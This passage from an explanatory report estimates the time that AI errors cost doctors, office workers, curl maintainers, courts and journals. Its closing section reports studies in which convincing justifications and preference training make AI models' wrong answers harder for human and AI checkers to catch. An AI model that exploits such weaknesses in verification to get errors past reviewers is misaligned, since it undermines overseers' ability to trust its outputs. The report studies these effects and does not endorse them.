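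Clinicians who ask kindly about chatbot advice will probably hear about more of it. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Zocdoc that when patients learn something from AI, they often say they learned it somewhere else, apparently because they worry he will be offended. He tells them that many doctors use AI too. He also suggests that they bring three questions in order of priority instead of a list of 20, which would save time whether or not the chatbot was right.

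Patients may want the doctor's explanation even when the chatbot has given them a correct one. Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, interviewed 20 people at an oncology clinic in Turkey. One woman had uploaded her biopsy report and learned from the chatbot that she had breast cancer before she had made an appointment. Participants said that the relief a chatbot gave them was temporary, and that lasting reassurance came mainly from their physician. The interviewer was an oncologist treating some of the participants, who may have been reluctant to say otherwise. But if they meant it, some of the time doctors spend going over a chatbot's answer goes to reassurance rather than correction, and better chatbots won't remove it.

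### A chatbot that shortened the visit

The best evidence that AI can save clinicians time comes from a randomised trial at two large hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients shortly before they see a specialist. They randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff or go straight to the specialist. The analysis included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

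Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes without PreA and 3.14 minutes for patients who had used it alone, a reduction of 28.7%. Having staff help patients use it made no significant difference. Patients who had used PreA also rated ease of communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 in the control group, so the shorter visits did not seem rushed to them.

Specialists spent 0.25 minutes reading PreA's report before the patient came in, compared with 0.07 minutes on the control group's form, which gave only age and sex. Including this reading time, PreA saved specialists about 1.1 minutes per patient. The patient spent 3.5 minutes answering the chatbot's questions, so each patient's total interview time rose from 4.4 minutes to 6.7. Most patients would otherwise have spent those minutes in a waiting room.

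Doctors in the trial also saw more patients, 28.5 per shift compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. This comparison was not randomised, and quicker or keener doctors may have been more willing to take part. The time saved may not fully explain the difference either. Each doctor saw about 12 patients who had used PreA, which would save about 13 or 14 minutes in total. That is enough for three or four more short consultations in a shift only if all 12 patients came in that shift.

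PreA differs from a consumer chatbot in several ways that probably explain the result, mainly that it gave the doctor a report. PreA asked about symptoms and medical history in eight to ten exchanges, then set out the history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests in a form a specialist could read in 15 seconds. Someone who has consulted ChatGPT usually brings a conclusion, and the doctor still has to take the history.

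PreA also led the conversation, so patients did not have to guess which symptoms mattered. Patients, health workers and doctors had helped to design it for this one purpose. The doctor knew what PreA had told the patient, which made any mistake easy to find.

Clinicians may have had few mistakes to correct. When experts compared a sample of PreA's reports with the specialists' own notes, the two disagreed in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on whether the experts looked at the history, diagnosis or tests. They agreed in most of the rest, but many notes were blank, so the true rate of disagreement may be higher. Either way, the trial measures how much time a good summary saves and provides little evidence of how much time clinicians lose to a wrong one.

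The setting also helped. Any summary is very useful to a specialist in a crowded hospital who meets a patient without a referral letter, while a family doctor who has known the patient for ten years already has most of what PreA would collect. Tao and colleagues caution that the time saved may depend on the high-volume, resource-limited hospitals where they ran the trial.

Even so, PreA shows that the same technology can lengthen or shorten a visit depending on what reaches the doctor. Staff interviewed by Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) for *Barriers and Facilitators to Physician-Patient Communication in Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* listed digital information among the obstacles to good communication, but also said that basic knowledge gained with the help of AI improves it. Tan (2026), an Australian GP, argues in *AI-informed patients* that such patients are "a solution, not a problem",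 and that GPs can teach them to use AI well. A patient who learns to ask the chatbot for a one-page history instead of a diagnosis would give the doctor something close to PreA's report.

### Visits brought forward, put off and abandoned

Chatbots also affect how many visits there are, and when. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 adults in Poland, of whom 519 had used AI before a medical visit. Just over half of the 519 (52%) said they had booked a visit sooner after using it. A separate question asked how AI had influenced their decision to contact a doctor:

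| Reported influence of AI | Share of the 519 |
|---|---|
| Contacted a doctor sooner | 35.5% |
| Delayed the decision | 18.7% |
| Decided not to go | 14.3% |
| No influence | 31.6% |

In answer to another question, 28% said they had at some point skipped a visit because the AI suggested they didn't need one. In the UK, a King's College London survey found that one adult in seven had asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service (Bowthorpe, 2026, *One in seven use chatbots instead of contacting GP*).

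None of this shows whether clinics end up with more work or less. A visit made a week early doesn't add to the total number of visits, and it may take less work if the doctor catches something before it gets worse. A patient who skips a visit because of a cold frees the appointment for someone else, but if the cold was really pneumonia, the patient may need a hospital bed later. The Polish survey did not cover what was wrong with people or what happened to them.

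Participants in the Oxford study who used chatbots tended to underestimate how serious their scenario was, which gives some reason for concern about people who don't seek care. But the control group did so too, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Chatbots may not make people more complacent than an ordinary search would, and they did not clearly send more people to hospital.

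The clearest sign of extra work in the Polish survey is the number of requests for tests and second opinions. Of the 827 people who had used AI for health and to whom the question applied, 51% had asked for additional tests and 36% for a second opinion, with some asking for both. Each test requires staff and equipment, and each second opinion requires another doctor's time. Some such requests turn out to be right, as Elliot Royce's was when a test found his blocked artery, while others end like Kerr's, with a clear scan and no explanation.

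Of the 377 respondents who had changed a health-related behaviour because of AI without first consulting a physician, 56 had stopped taking a medicine. If stopping was a mistake, it may take up far more of a doctor's time than a conversation beforehand would have.

The percentages would probably be lower in Poland as a whole. The researchers, who work mainly at the private healthcare company LUX MED, recruited on Instagram, starting from the lead author's account about AI. About two-thirds of respondents were under 45, compared with about 43% of Polish adults. The survey also didn't confirm that a visit followed each use of AI, so it can't show how often patients avoid telling their doctors about using it. Still, 82.5% of the 519 said they hadn't told a doctor, most often because they feared a bad reaction.

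### What a timed study would have to record

The surveys record opinions about consumer chatbots, while PreA's trial measured clinicians' time with a different kind of chatbot. To find out whether patients who use consumer chatbots on their own phones take more of a clinician's time, researchers would need to measure the time clinicians spend with them.

The length of a visit is easy to measure. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* describes two planned trials in which a research assistant will note when the patient enters and leaves the doctor's office. The trials will test medical documents that an AI has rewritten in plain language, so they won't answer the question about chatbot advice. But their planners recognize that visits could get longer, because patients who understand their documents may ask more questions, or shorter,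 because the doctor may spend less time on the basics.

Many patients won't tell their doctor that they used a chatbot, so a researcher should ask them privately before the visit and, with permission, keep a copy of the conversation. Clinicians outside the study could then judge whether the advice was right and whether the patient had understood it. Without that step, a study could not separate the time doctors spend correcting errors from the time they spend answering good questions.

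Simply comparing visit lengths for people who do and don't use chatbots would be misleading, because people with a frightening or puzzling illness are more likely to consult a chatbot and more likely to need a long visit anyway. Researchers could avoid this bias by randomly assigning people who have already booked an appointment to prepare with either a chatbot or their usual sources. They could then use an observer or a recording to time how long the clinician spends correcting advice, taking the history and planning treatment.

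The study should follow patients for several weeks after the visit to count messages, extra tests and return visits. Patients may not stay convinced by a correction, so a doctor could appear to save time in the first visit but lose it in the second. The study would also have to recruit a separate group of people before they decide whether to see a doctor, because those who decide not to go never appear in a clinic's records.

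The number of patients a study needs depends on how much visit lengths vary. In the PreA trial, the standard deviation was about 2.5 minutes, so 100 patients per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-minute difference. Longer visits vary more, and with a standard deviation of eight minutes, the study would need about 1,000 patients per group. This may be one reason it is easier to ask doctors for their opinion.

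### One extra minute, and who pays for it

Until someone does such a study, invented numbers can illustrate how much time these visits might add. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day in 15-minute appointments. The table gives the extra minutes per day for different shares of patients who bring chatbot advice and different average increases in the length of their visits.

| Share of visits with chatbot advice | One extra minute each | Three extra minutes each | Ten extra minutes each |
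|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 25% | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 100 |

One extra minute in a quarter of visits adds five minutes to the day, which a doctor might not notice. That adds up to about 18 hours, or 73 appointments, over 220 working days. Ten extra minutes in a quarter of visits would use up more than three appointments every day. Robert Wachter sometimes spends ten minutes talking a patient out of a chatbot's recommendation, but nothing suggests that this happens every time a patient brings chatbot advice.

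An average can also hide a few very long visits among many short ones. If a well-prepared patient saves the doctor one minute and a misinformed one adds ten, the doctor loses time overall when more than one AI-informed patient in 11 is misinformed. If a correction adds only three minutes, the doctor loses time when more than one in four needs it. In the Oxford study, about two in three chatbot users failed to name a relevant condition, which is well above both limits. But many of them would also have been wrong without a chatbot, and a doctor can often correct a patient while explaining the diagnosis, without taking extra time.

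Who bears the extra time depends on what the doctor does when a visit is about to run over. The doctor may let it run over, then finish late or write up notes in the evening. A salaried doctor usually gets no extra pay for that and so loses personal time. If the clinic pays overtime, the clinic bears the cost.

The patients in the waiting room may lose the time instead. If the third of ten appointments in a morning runs ten minutes over and the doctor never catches up, the remaining seven patients each wait ten minutes longer, for a total of 70 minutes. To catch up, the doctor has to take those minutes from somebody's appointment. The lost time is an externality for the doctor and the other patients because they didn't choose the chatbot, and the company that runs it bears none of the loss.

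A clinic that expects overruns can book longer appointments. The doctor then sees fewer people, so either the clinic loses income or insurers and taxpayers pay more for each visit. Insurers and taxpayers also cover much of the cost of extra scans and second opinions, though some patients pay a share.

Time saved doesn't automatically go to patients either. Doctors in the PreA trial saw more people per shift, but their patients waited about as long as those of similar doctors outside the trial. The extra appointments help people who would otherwise not have got one, but they don't give each patient a longer conversation. Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients* (2026) describes a conference discussion of consumer chatbots that turned into a debate about payment incentives. A clinic paid per visit has a reason to fill the saved time with more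 visits.

When the doctor ends every visit on time, most of the burden falls on the patient who consulted the chatbot. Almalki and AlMubarak point out that correcting misinformation takes time away from planning treatment. If a patient spends ten minutes of a 15-minute appointment on a disease she doesn't have, only five remain for her actual illness. Strictly, this loss is not an externality, since she chose to ask the chatbot, though she could hardly have known that its answer would use up her appointment. If five minutes are not enough, she will need a second visit, which somebody has to pay for.

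## How much repair work AI errors cause in offices, software projects and courts

BetterUp, an American coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in September 2025 about workslop, AI-generated work that only looks finished. In the previous month, 40% had received some, and they reported spending nearly two hours on each case. BetterUp's widely quoted estimate of the resulting loss is $186 a month for each affected employee.

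### What the $186 includes

The researchers calculated the $186 monthly cost from self-reported salaries and time spent on workslop, according to Fortune (2025). BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* gives the time per case as 1 hour 56 minutes. At one case a month per affected person, $186 would mean pay of $96 an hour, or about $200,000 a year, so the figure probably covers two or three cases a month.

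BetterUp estimates the cost for a company of 10,000 people at $9 million a year. It multiplies $186 a month by the 40% of employees who are affected and by 12 months, which gives about $8.9 million, and rounds up. On its website, BetterUp also calls the $186 a monthly cost "per employee", but if all 10,000 employees lost that much, the total would be about $22 million a year.

Most of this time is not an extra cost of AI. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, explains in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* that each case takes about 20 minutes more than it would have if the sender hadn't used AI. The recipient would have spent the other 96 minutes anyway, dealing with a colleague's unaided work. At the same rates of pay, the figures become much smaller:

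| | Time per case | Per affected employee, per month | Company of 10,000, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time spent on workslop | 116 minutes | $186 | $8.9 million |
| Extra time because the sender used AI | 20 minutes | $32 | $1.5 million |

Even the bottom row isn't a net cost, because it doesn't subtract the time the sender saved.

The 20 minutes is presumably a guess, since nobody can know how long it would have taken to fix a document that nobody wrote. It is also a figure per document, and AI may lead people to send more documents. Suppose an employee writes ten weak reports a month by hand. Each takes two hours to write and takes a colleague 96 minutes to deal with, so the ten take 36 hours in total. With AI, each report takes one hour to write and 116 minutes to deal with, and the total falls to about 29 hours. But if the employee now sends 15 reports because they are so easy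 to write, the total rises to 44 hours, and the office has lost time unless the extra five are worth having.

BetterUp also estimates from the survey that 15.4% of all the work people receive is workslop. If an affected employee gets three cases a month, that implies only about 20 pieces of work a month, which seems far too few if emails count. Respondents may have overestimated the share or reported only the worst cases. They also had to judge for themselves whether AI had written something, and may have mistaken a colleague's ordinary bad writing for AI output.

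Fortune reports that just under half of workslop passes between colleagues at the same level. Of the respondents, 18% received it from people who report to them and 16% from managers or others above them. A manager can return a bad draft to its author, but an employee who gets one from a manager will usually just fix it.

A survey by Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, found that rework uses up about 37% of the time AI saves, leaving workers with 63%. A similar survey by Zapier, which sells tools for automating office tasks, found that people spend 4.5 hours a week fixing AI output, yet 92% said AI made them more productive. Both of Zapier's findings can be true if AI saves people more than 4.5 hours a week. A worker who fit both companies' figures would save about 12 hours a week before rework.

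BetterUp, Workday and Zapier all sell services to companies that want to get more out of their staff or software, and all three relied on workers' memories. A trial that timed software developers found such memories unreliable.

### Software developers against the clock

In the first half of 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, splitting large ones into pieces of an hour or two, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, yet afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

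That figure is the net effect on the developer's time. It includes the time spent writing prompts, waiting, and checking and repairing the AI's code, minus whatever time the AI saved. So in early 2025, AI probably created more work than it saved for people who knew their own code very well.

That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. The uncertainty ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

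METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Timing became less reliable too, since developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

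METR has since tried cheaper methods, which give much higher estimates of how much AI helps. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The tasks appeared to go 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI, which METR treats as a loose upper limit. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

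Speed and value differ partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if nobody needed it, that hour is lost. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they know how badly the developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed.

AI therefore probably now saves developers time even after they have fixed its mistakes, though nobody has a good estimate of how much. The trials also timed only the person doing the task, so they missed any time that colleagues spend reviewing the code or customers lose to bugs, which may offset some of the time the developer saved. Some newer coding tests do assess whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's changes.

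### False alarms at curl

Maintainers of open-source software often have to deal with AI output from strangers. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations by its founder Daniel Stenberg's estimate. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. During 2025 it received more and more AI-assisted reports of flaws that did not exist.

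A maintainer can't ignore a plausible report of a security flaw, because a real flaw could put many users at risk. Somebody has to read the code and work out whether the attack is possible. The sender may earn a bounty and loses nothing if the report is wrong. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith.

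Stenberg tried several other remedies before he ended the bounty, according to the Linux news site LWN. He added a form that required people to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He tried banning people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

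A ban that people obeyed would also have deprived the project of good reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a post that collects news coverage of the end of the bounty, notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

The problem was gone within a few months. In his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the "slop situation is not a problem anymore", although almost every report now involved AI to some degree. He dates the change to about March 2026, when curl returned to HackerOne, a platform for handling security reports, after trying GitHub.

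Removing the money probably drove away people who sent reports in the hope of a payout. But AI models were also getting better at finding real flaws, and curl changed platforms twice in the same period, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. The maintainers may have no more free time than before because, as Stenberg's title suggests, good reports also create work. Someone has to confirm and fix each flaw. AI errors didn't create that work, though. The flaws were already in the code, and fixing them makes curl's users safer.

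### Who looks for a case that does not exist

When a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented court decision, the opposing lawyers have to answer an argument that has no support. The judge and the clerks may also search for the decision. Finding a real decision is quick, but confirming that one does not exist takes longer, because a case missing from one database could be in another.

Free tools can now check whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes one from the non-profit Free Law Project that looks up a single citation, and a version for software developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the project's records. But somebody still has to read each case to see whether it supports the lawyer's point, and use a separate service to find out whether a later court has overturned it.

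Answers from specialised research tools still need to be checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that search real documents before they answer.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of that year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by the time of the article. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. He started the database to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in court, and has concluded that there aren't that many cases, "all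 things considered".

His database misses some invented citations because nobody noticed them or the court didn't discuss them. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that the database also includes cases where the court only gave a warning. If each of the 2,334 cases wasted 20 hours of other people's time, the total would be about 47,000 hours, or 26 working years, spread over more than three years and dozens of countries. Even if the true number of cases were several times higher, the time lost would be small for a profession of this size.

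The extra checking of briefs that turn out to be fine could easily take more time than dealing with the ones that cite invented cases. If fear of invented cases added ten minutes of checking to each of a million filings, it would add about 167,000 hours. Nobody has measured this time, and Charlotin's database can't include it, because courts have no reason to write about checks that find nothing wrong.

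### Fines, fees and the lawyer who missed the fakes

A court can fine a person who files a brief containing AI errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, a lawyer had used AI to "enhance" his brief, and 21 of its 23 quotations from court decisions were fabricated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty*. The court fined him $10,000. According to the law firm WSHB's *First published opinion on AI fabricated citations in legal briefs*, the justices had spent "excessive time" looking for the cases and researching the law themselves, and he had to pay the fine to the court's clerk.

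The other side's lawyers asked for their fees but got nothing, because they had not noticed the fake quotations until the court raised the matter and had not documented their costs. LawSites' *A new wrinkle in AI hallucination cases* (2025) describes the ruling as perhaps the first to consider whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations. ABA Journal reports that courts have since admonished other lawyers for missing such citations, and that judges in at least two cases have refused fees or other relief because of it.

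This gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' briefs, and catching a fake early saves the court time. But it also moves some of the checking from the person who used AI to someone who didn't. Suppose a lawyer spends an hour checking each incoming brief, and one in 50 contains an invented case. Even if the court awards full fees for every fake the lawyer finds, the lawyer recovers fees for one hour in 50, and the clients pay for the other 49.

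Vaquill counted 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involved a lawyer, as of October 2026, and found a dollar amount for fines or fee awards in 158 of them. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts mix fines, which usually go to the court, with fee awards, which compensate the other side.

A fine of $3,000 is a weak deterrent on its own. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and checking a brief takes an hour, the fine makes the check worthwhile only if the chance of paying it is at least 10%. If one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case, the court would have to catch and fine every one to reach that threshold. In practice, lawyers have more to fear from an angry client, a referral to the state bar or their name in the news.

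Those threats matter less to people without lawyers, who account for most of the known cases, as Hicks notes. They have no licence to lose, and many use AI because they can't get a lawyer. A court can order them to pay the other side's fees, but the other side may never get the money. The court can also reject the filing, though only after someone has spent time reading it.

### A refund for the Australian government

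Clients who pay for expert advice face the same problem, because they usually lack the time or knowledge to check it. In 2025 the Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of a computer system that enforces rules for welfare recipients. The published report cited academic work that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and refunded the last instalment of its fee.

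The government had already paid and had published the errors under its own name. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, recognised that some of the references couldn't be real. The government got some money back through the refund, but none of it went to Rudge, who was in much the same position as David Bond when he reviewed Joe Riley's report.

A refund is still a better incentive than a fine in one respect, because it goes to the party that bought the faulty work. A contract could also, for example, require the consultant to pay an independent reviewer if the client finds an invented source. This would cost little for a firm that checks its references, and the client would not have to argue over how much of the report an error has spoiled. It would not help with mistakes that nobody discovers.

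### Limits on volume and proof of understanding

Scientific papers contain many undiscovered mistakes of this kind. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Yin and collaborators audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 citations of nonexistent work. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

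arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has begun to ban authors whose papers contain obvious AI mistakes such as invented references. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained that the aim was largely to stop people from repeatedly sending in very bad papers, in remarks reproduced on the blog Economist Writing Every Day. Like a court's fine, a ban works only after a moderator has found something wrong.

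On 1 October 2026 arXiv added a limit of two submissions per author per month, which doesn't depend on finding errors. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. The site received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. They produced almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators, or more than one for every five submissions.

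The cap applies equally to good and bad papers, so a careful scientist with three good results has to hold one back, while someone who writes one bad paper a month is unaffected. The biologist Prachee Avasthi objects that volunteers' time now limits how much science people can publish, even though AI lets researchers get from question to result much faster. Avasthi (2026) also points out that rejected papers count towards the limit.

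STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further for its 2027 meeting. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee worries about being flooded with papers, but also about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding the solution. Such a paper may be entirely correct, but its author may be unable to answer basic questions about it when presenting it at the conference.

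Authors may therefore submit at most five papers, under their own names and in public. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk about each one. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to make their slides with AI but require a human author to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

The videos make authors do some work before reviewers have to do any. This should deter people who would otherwise submit a paper they had barely read. But STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the last two years and slightly more than the committee had expected. If each video took five hours to prepare, authors spent more than 8,000 hours on them, and many of those authors presumably understood their papers well. Any estimate of the extra work AI has caused for the conference should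 include that time, even though making the videos doesn't correct any errors.

These measures differ in who gets something back and in what can go wrong:

| Measure | Who benefits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The court that receives it | The other side still pays its own costs |
| Fee award | The other side in the case | The person who filed the brief may be unable to pay |
| Refund | The client | Outsiders who find the errors get nothing |
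| Ending a reward, as curl did | Maintainers | Honest researchers also lose their pay |
| Submission cap | Moderators and reviewers | Careful authors have to wait |
| Required talk | Reviewers and the audience | Every author spends time on it |

Fines, fee awards and refunds don't burden careful people, but they work only if someone finds the error and can prove who made it. They work well for invented citations, because nobody can argue that a nonexistent case is real. A misleading summary of a real case is much harder to punish. Caps on submissions and required discussions still work when errors are hard to find, but they burden everyone. They make the most sense where people submit more than anyone can check and have little to lose.

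Another option is to make people confirm that they have checked. UNC Law Library mentions a court rule requiring filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". This takes honest lawyers no extra time, since they should be checking anyway, and makes it harder for careless ones to plead ignorance. But curl's disclosure form shows that such a statement can quickly become useless when the signer is anonymous and faces no penalty for lying. A lawyer's statement is more reliable because a court can punish the lawyer if it is false.

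### The missing half of the account

To get a net figure for an office, researchers would have to record both the time people spend writing documents and the time their colleagues spend on them afterwards. A company could give an AI tool to randomly chosen teams, then log both times and the number of documents for every team, with or without the tool. It should assign whole teams because the extra work often falls on colleagues. If it assigned individuals instead, a person with AI could save an hour while a colleague without it lost two fixing the result, and the tool would look better than it was.

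The number of documents needs its own column. If a team using AI produces 50% more documents, someone has to judge whether the extra ones were useful, ideally without knowing which team produced them. Otherwise a company could mistake unread reports for a gain in productivity.

Software projects already keep much of the necessary data. Most record who reviewed a change, how many times it went back to its author and whether a later change had to repair it. Researchers could add the reviewers' hours to a trial like METR's, then follow the code for about six months to count the bugs. For curl, the most useful numbers would be the hours maintainers spent on false reports before and after January 2026, and the number of real flaws AI-assisted reports helped them fix.

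Courts would be the hardest to measure, because lawyers made citation errors long before they had AI. Researchers would need to check a random sample of briefs from before 2022 and another from today, including briefs that nobody has complained about. They would also need time records from clerks and opposing lawyers, and an estimate of how many hours AI saved in drafting. A law firm that bills by the hour may pass those savings on to its client, but the opposing client still pays for the extra checks.

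## Whether errors are harder to spot in more accurate models

An invented citation is fairly easy to prove fake once somebody looks it up. Better models make fewer mistakes of that kind, and the mistakes that remain could be the ones that take longest to find. People would then have to spend longer on each answer to catch the same share of errors.

In April 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested this by measuring error verifiability, their term for how well an AI answer's explanation helps a reader tell whether the answer is right.

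### How the score works

A rater first judges whether a model's answer to a question is correct, without seeing any explanation. If that verdict is right, the answer counts as easy to judge, and otherwise as hard. A rater then judges the same answer together with the model's justification, meaning whatever reasoning the model shows its user. There are four cases, because both easy and hard answers can be correct or incorrect. For each case, the researchers calculate how often raters who have seen the justification reach the right verdict, and the score is the average of those four rates.

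Averaging in this way gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones, even when errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. A rater who accepts every answer gives 90 correct verdicts, while a careful rater who catches eight of the ten errors but rejects ten right answers gives only 88. Counting correct verdicts would therefore rank the careless rater higher. The balanced score is 0.5 for the careless rater, no better than tossing a coin, and about 0.84 for the careful one, if the careful rater does equally well on easy and hard answers.

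Zhu and colleagues used three small AI models to score seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. The most accurate models tended to get the lowest scores. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, three small open models were right 75% to 88% of the time and scored between 0.76 and 0.80, while the other four were right at least 93% of the time and scored between 0.57 and 0.65. Llama 4 Maverick was a clear exception on harder maths problems, with 90% accuracy and the best score of all, 0.83.

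Two models' results on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, show where the loss comes from:

| Case | Rater who accepts everything | OLMo2-7B (56% accurate) | DeepSeek-V3 (83% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, hard to judge | 0 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Wrong answer, easy to judge | 0 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Right answer, hard to judge | 1 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Right answer, easy to judge | 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
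| Score | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

When the raters saw DeepSeek's justifications, they accepted nearly all of its answers. This made their judgments more accurate when DeepSeek was right but less accurate when it was wrong, even for wrong answers that raters had spotted without the justification. If easy and hard cases were equally common, the raters would have accepted about 15 wrong answers per 100 questions from OLMo2 and 14 from DeepSeek, although DeepSeek made fewer than half as many mistakes.

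Training can have a similar effect within a single model. Near the end of training, developers often use preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of answer that people or other models prefer when comparing two. For a small model called Tulu 3.1, the score on hard-to-judge wrong answers in GSM8K fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after this stage. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing removed clues that something was wrong. The score then rose to 0.656 in the finished model, whose overall score was higher than before any of this training.

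Preference training also nearly halved the number of wrong answers, from 34 per 100 to 18. On the same assumption about easy and hard cases, the raters would have missed about seven errors per 100 questions before the training and five after it, so fewer errors would have got through even though the remaining ones were harder to catch.

The size of the drop is uncertain too. In different parts of the paper, the finished Tulu model gets 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424 for hard-to-judge wrong answers on GSM8K. That spread is about twice the drop after preference training. Scores for the best models may be even less stable, because a model with 98% accuracy gets only about four questions in 200 wrong.

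### Nineteen students and a harder set of questions

The raters in these comparisons were AI models, so the researchers also tested 19 university students who had passed a screening test in maths and English. The students judged answers to competition-style maths problems correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification.

Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the two figures amount to 127 and 123 correct verdicts out of 152. A gap of four could easily be chance. The results show no sign that justifications helped these students, and only weak evidence that they did harm. Also, half the answers in the study were wrong, whereas someone who uses a good model may see one wrong answer in 20 and stop looking for errors.

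The AI raters agreed with the students only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also had to judge the justification immediately. When they could reason first, their accuracy on the students' problems rose from 85% to 91%. A reader who takes time over an answer may therefore do better than the main results imply, though the check would take longer.

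A bigger problem is that the models got different questions wrong. A strong model fails mostly on hard questions, while a weak model also fails on easy ones. The strong model's errors would then be harder to spot even if its explanations were no more convincing than the weak model's.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) dealt with much of this problem in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 AI models answer each question 64 times, then used the same models as checkers. To compare how often the checkers caught errors, they kept only questions that every model had got wrong at least once. When Qwen2.5-72B checked maths answers, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones from the weak Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Question difficulty had no clear effect on how many wrong answers the checkers caught.

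Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the text of the answers. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which gave the checker something to object to. Strong models made a mistake early on, such as omitting a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern with more capable checkers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at maths, more easily than errors by the other two.

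The fall from 68% to 17% is an unusually steep example, and two models from the Qwen family may share some blind spots. But nearly every checker showed the same trend. A checker that catches 17% of errors misses 83% of them, about 2.6 times as many as one that catches 68%. With that drop, fewer errors get through only if the better model makes less than about 39% as many as the weaker one. In a test on fairly easy maths problems, the larger Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it marked as wrong, the difference was 2.5 points.

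This is good evidence that stronger models' errors are harder for AI checkers to catch, at least when the question has one right answer. Whether the same holds for people is still mostly a guess, because the only people tested were those 19 students, who did not compare weak and strong models.

### Doctors who had the evidence

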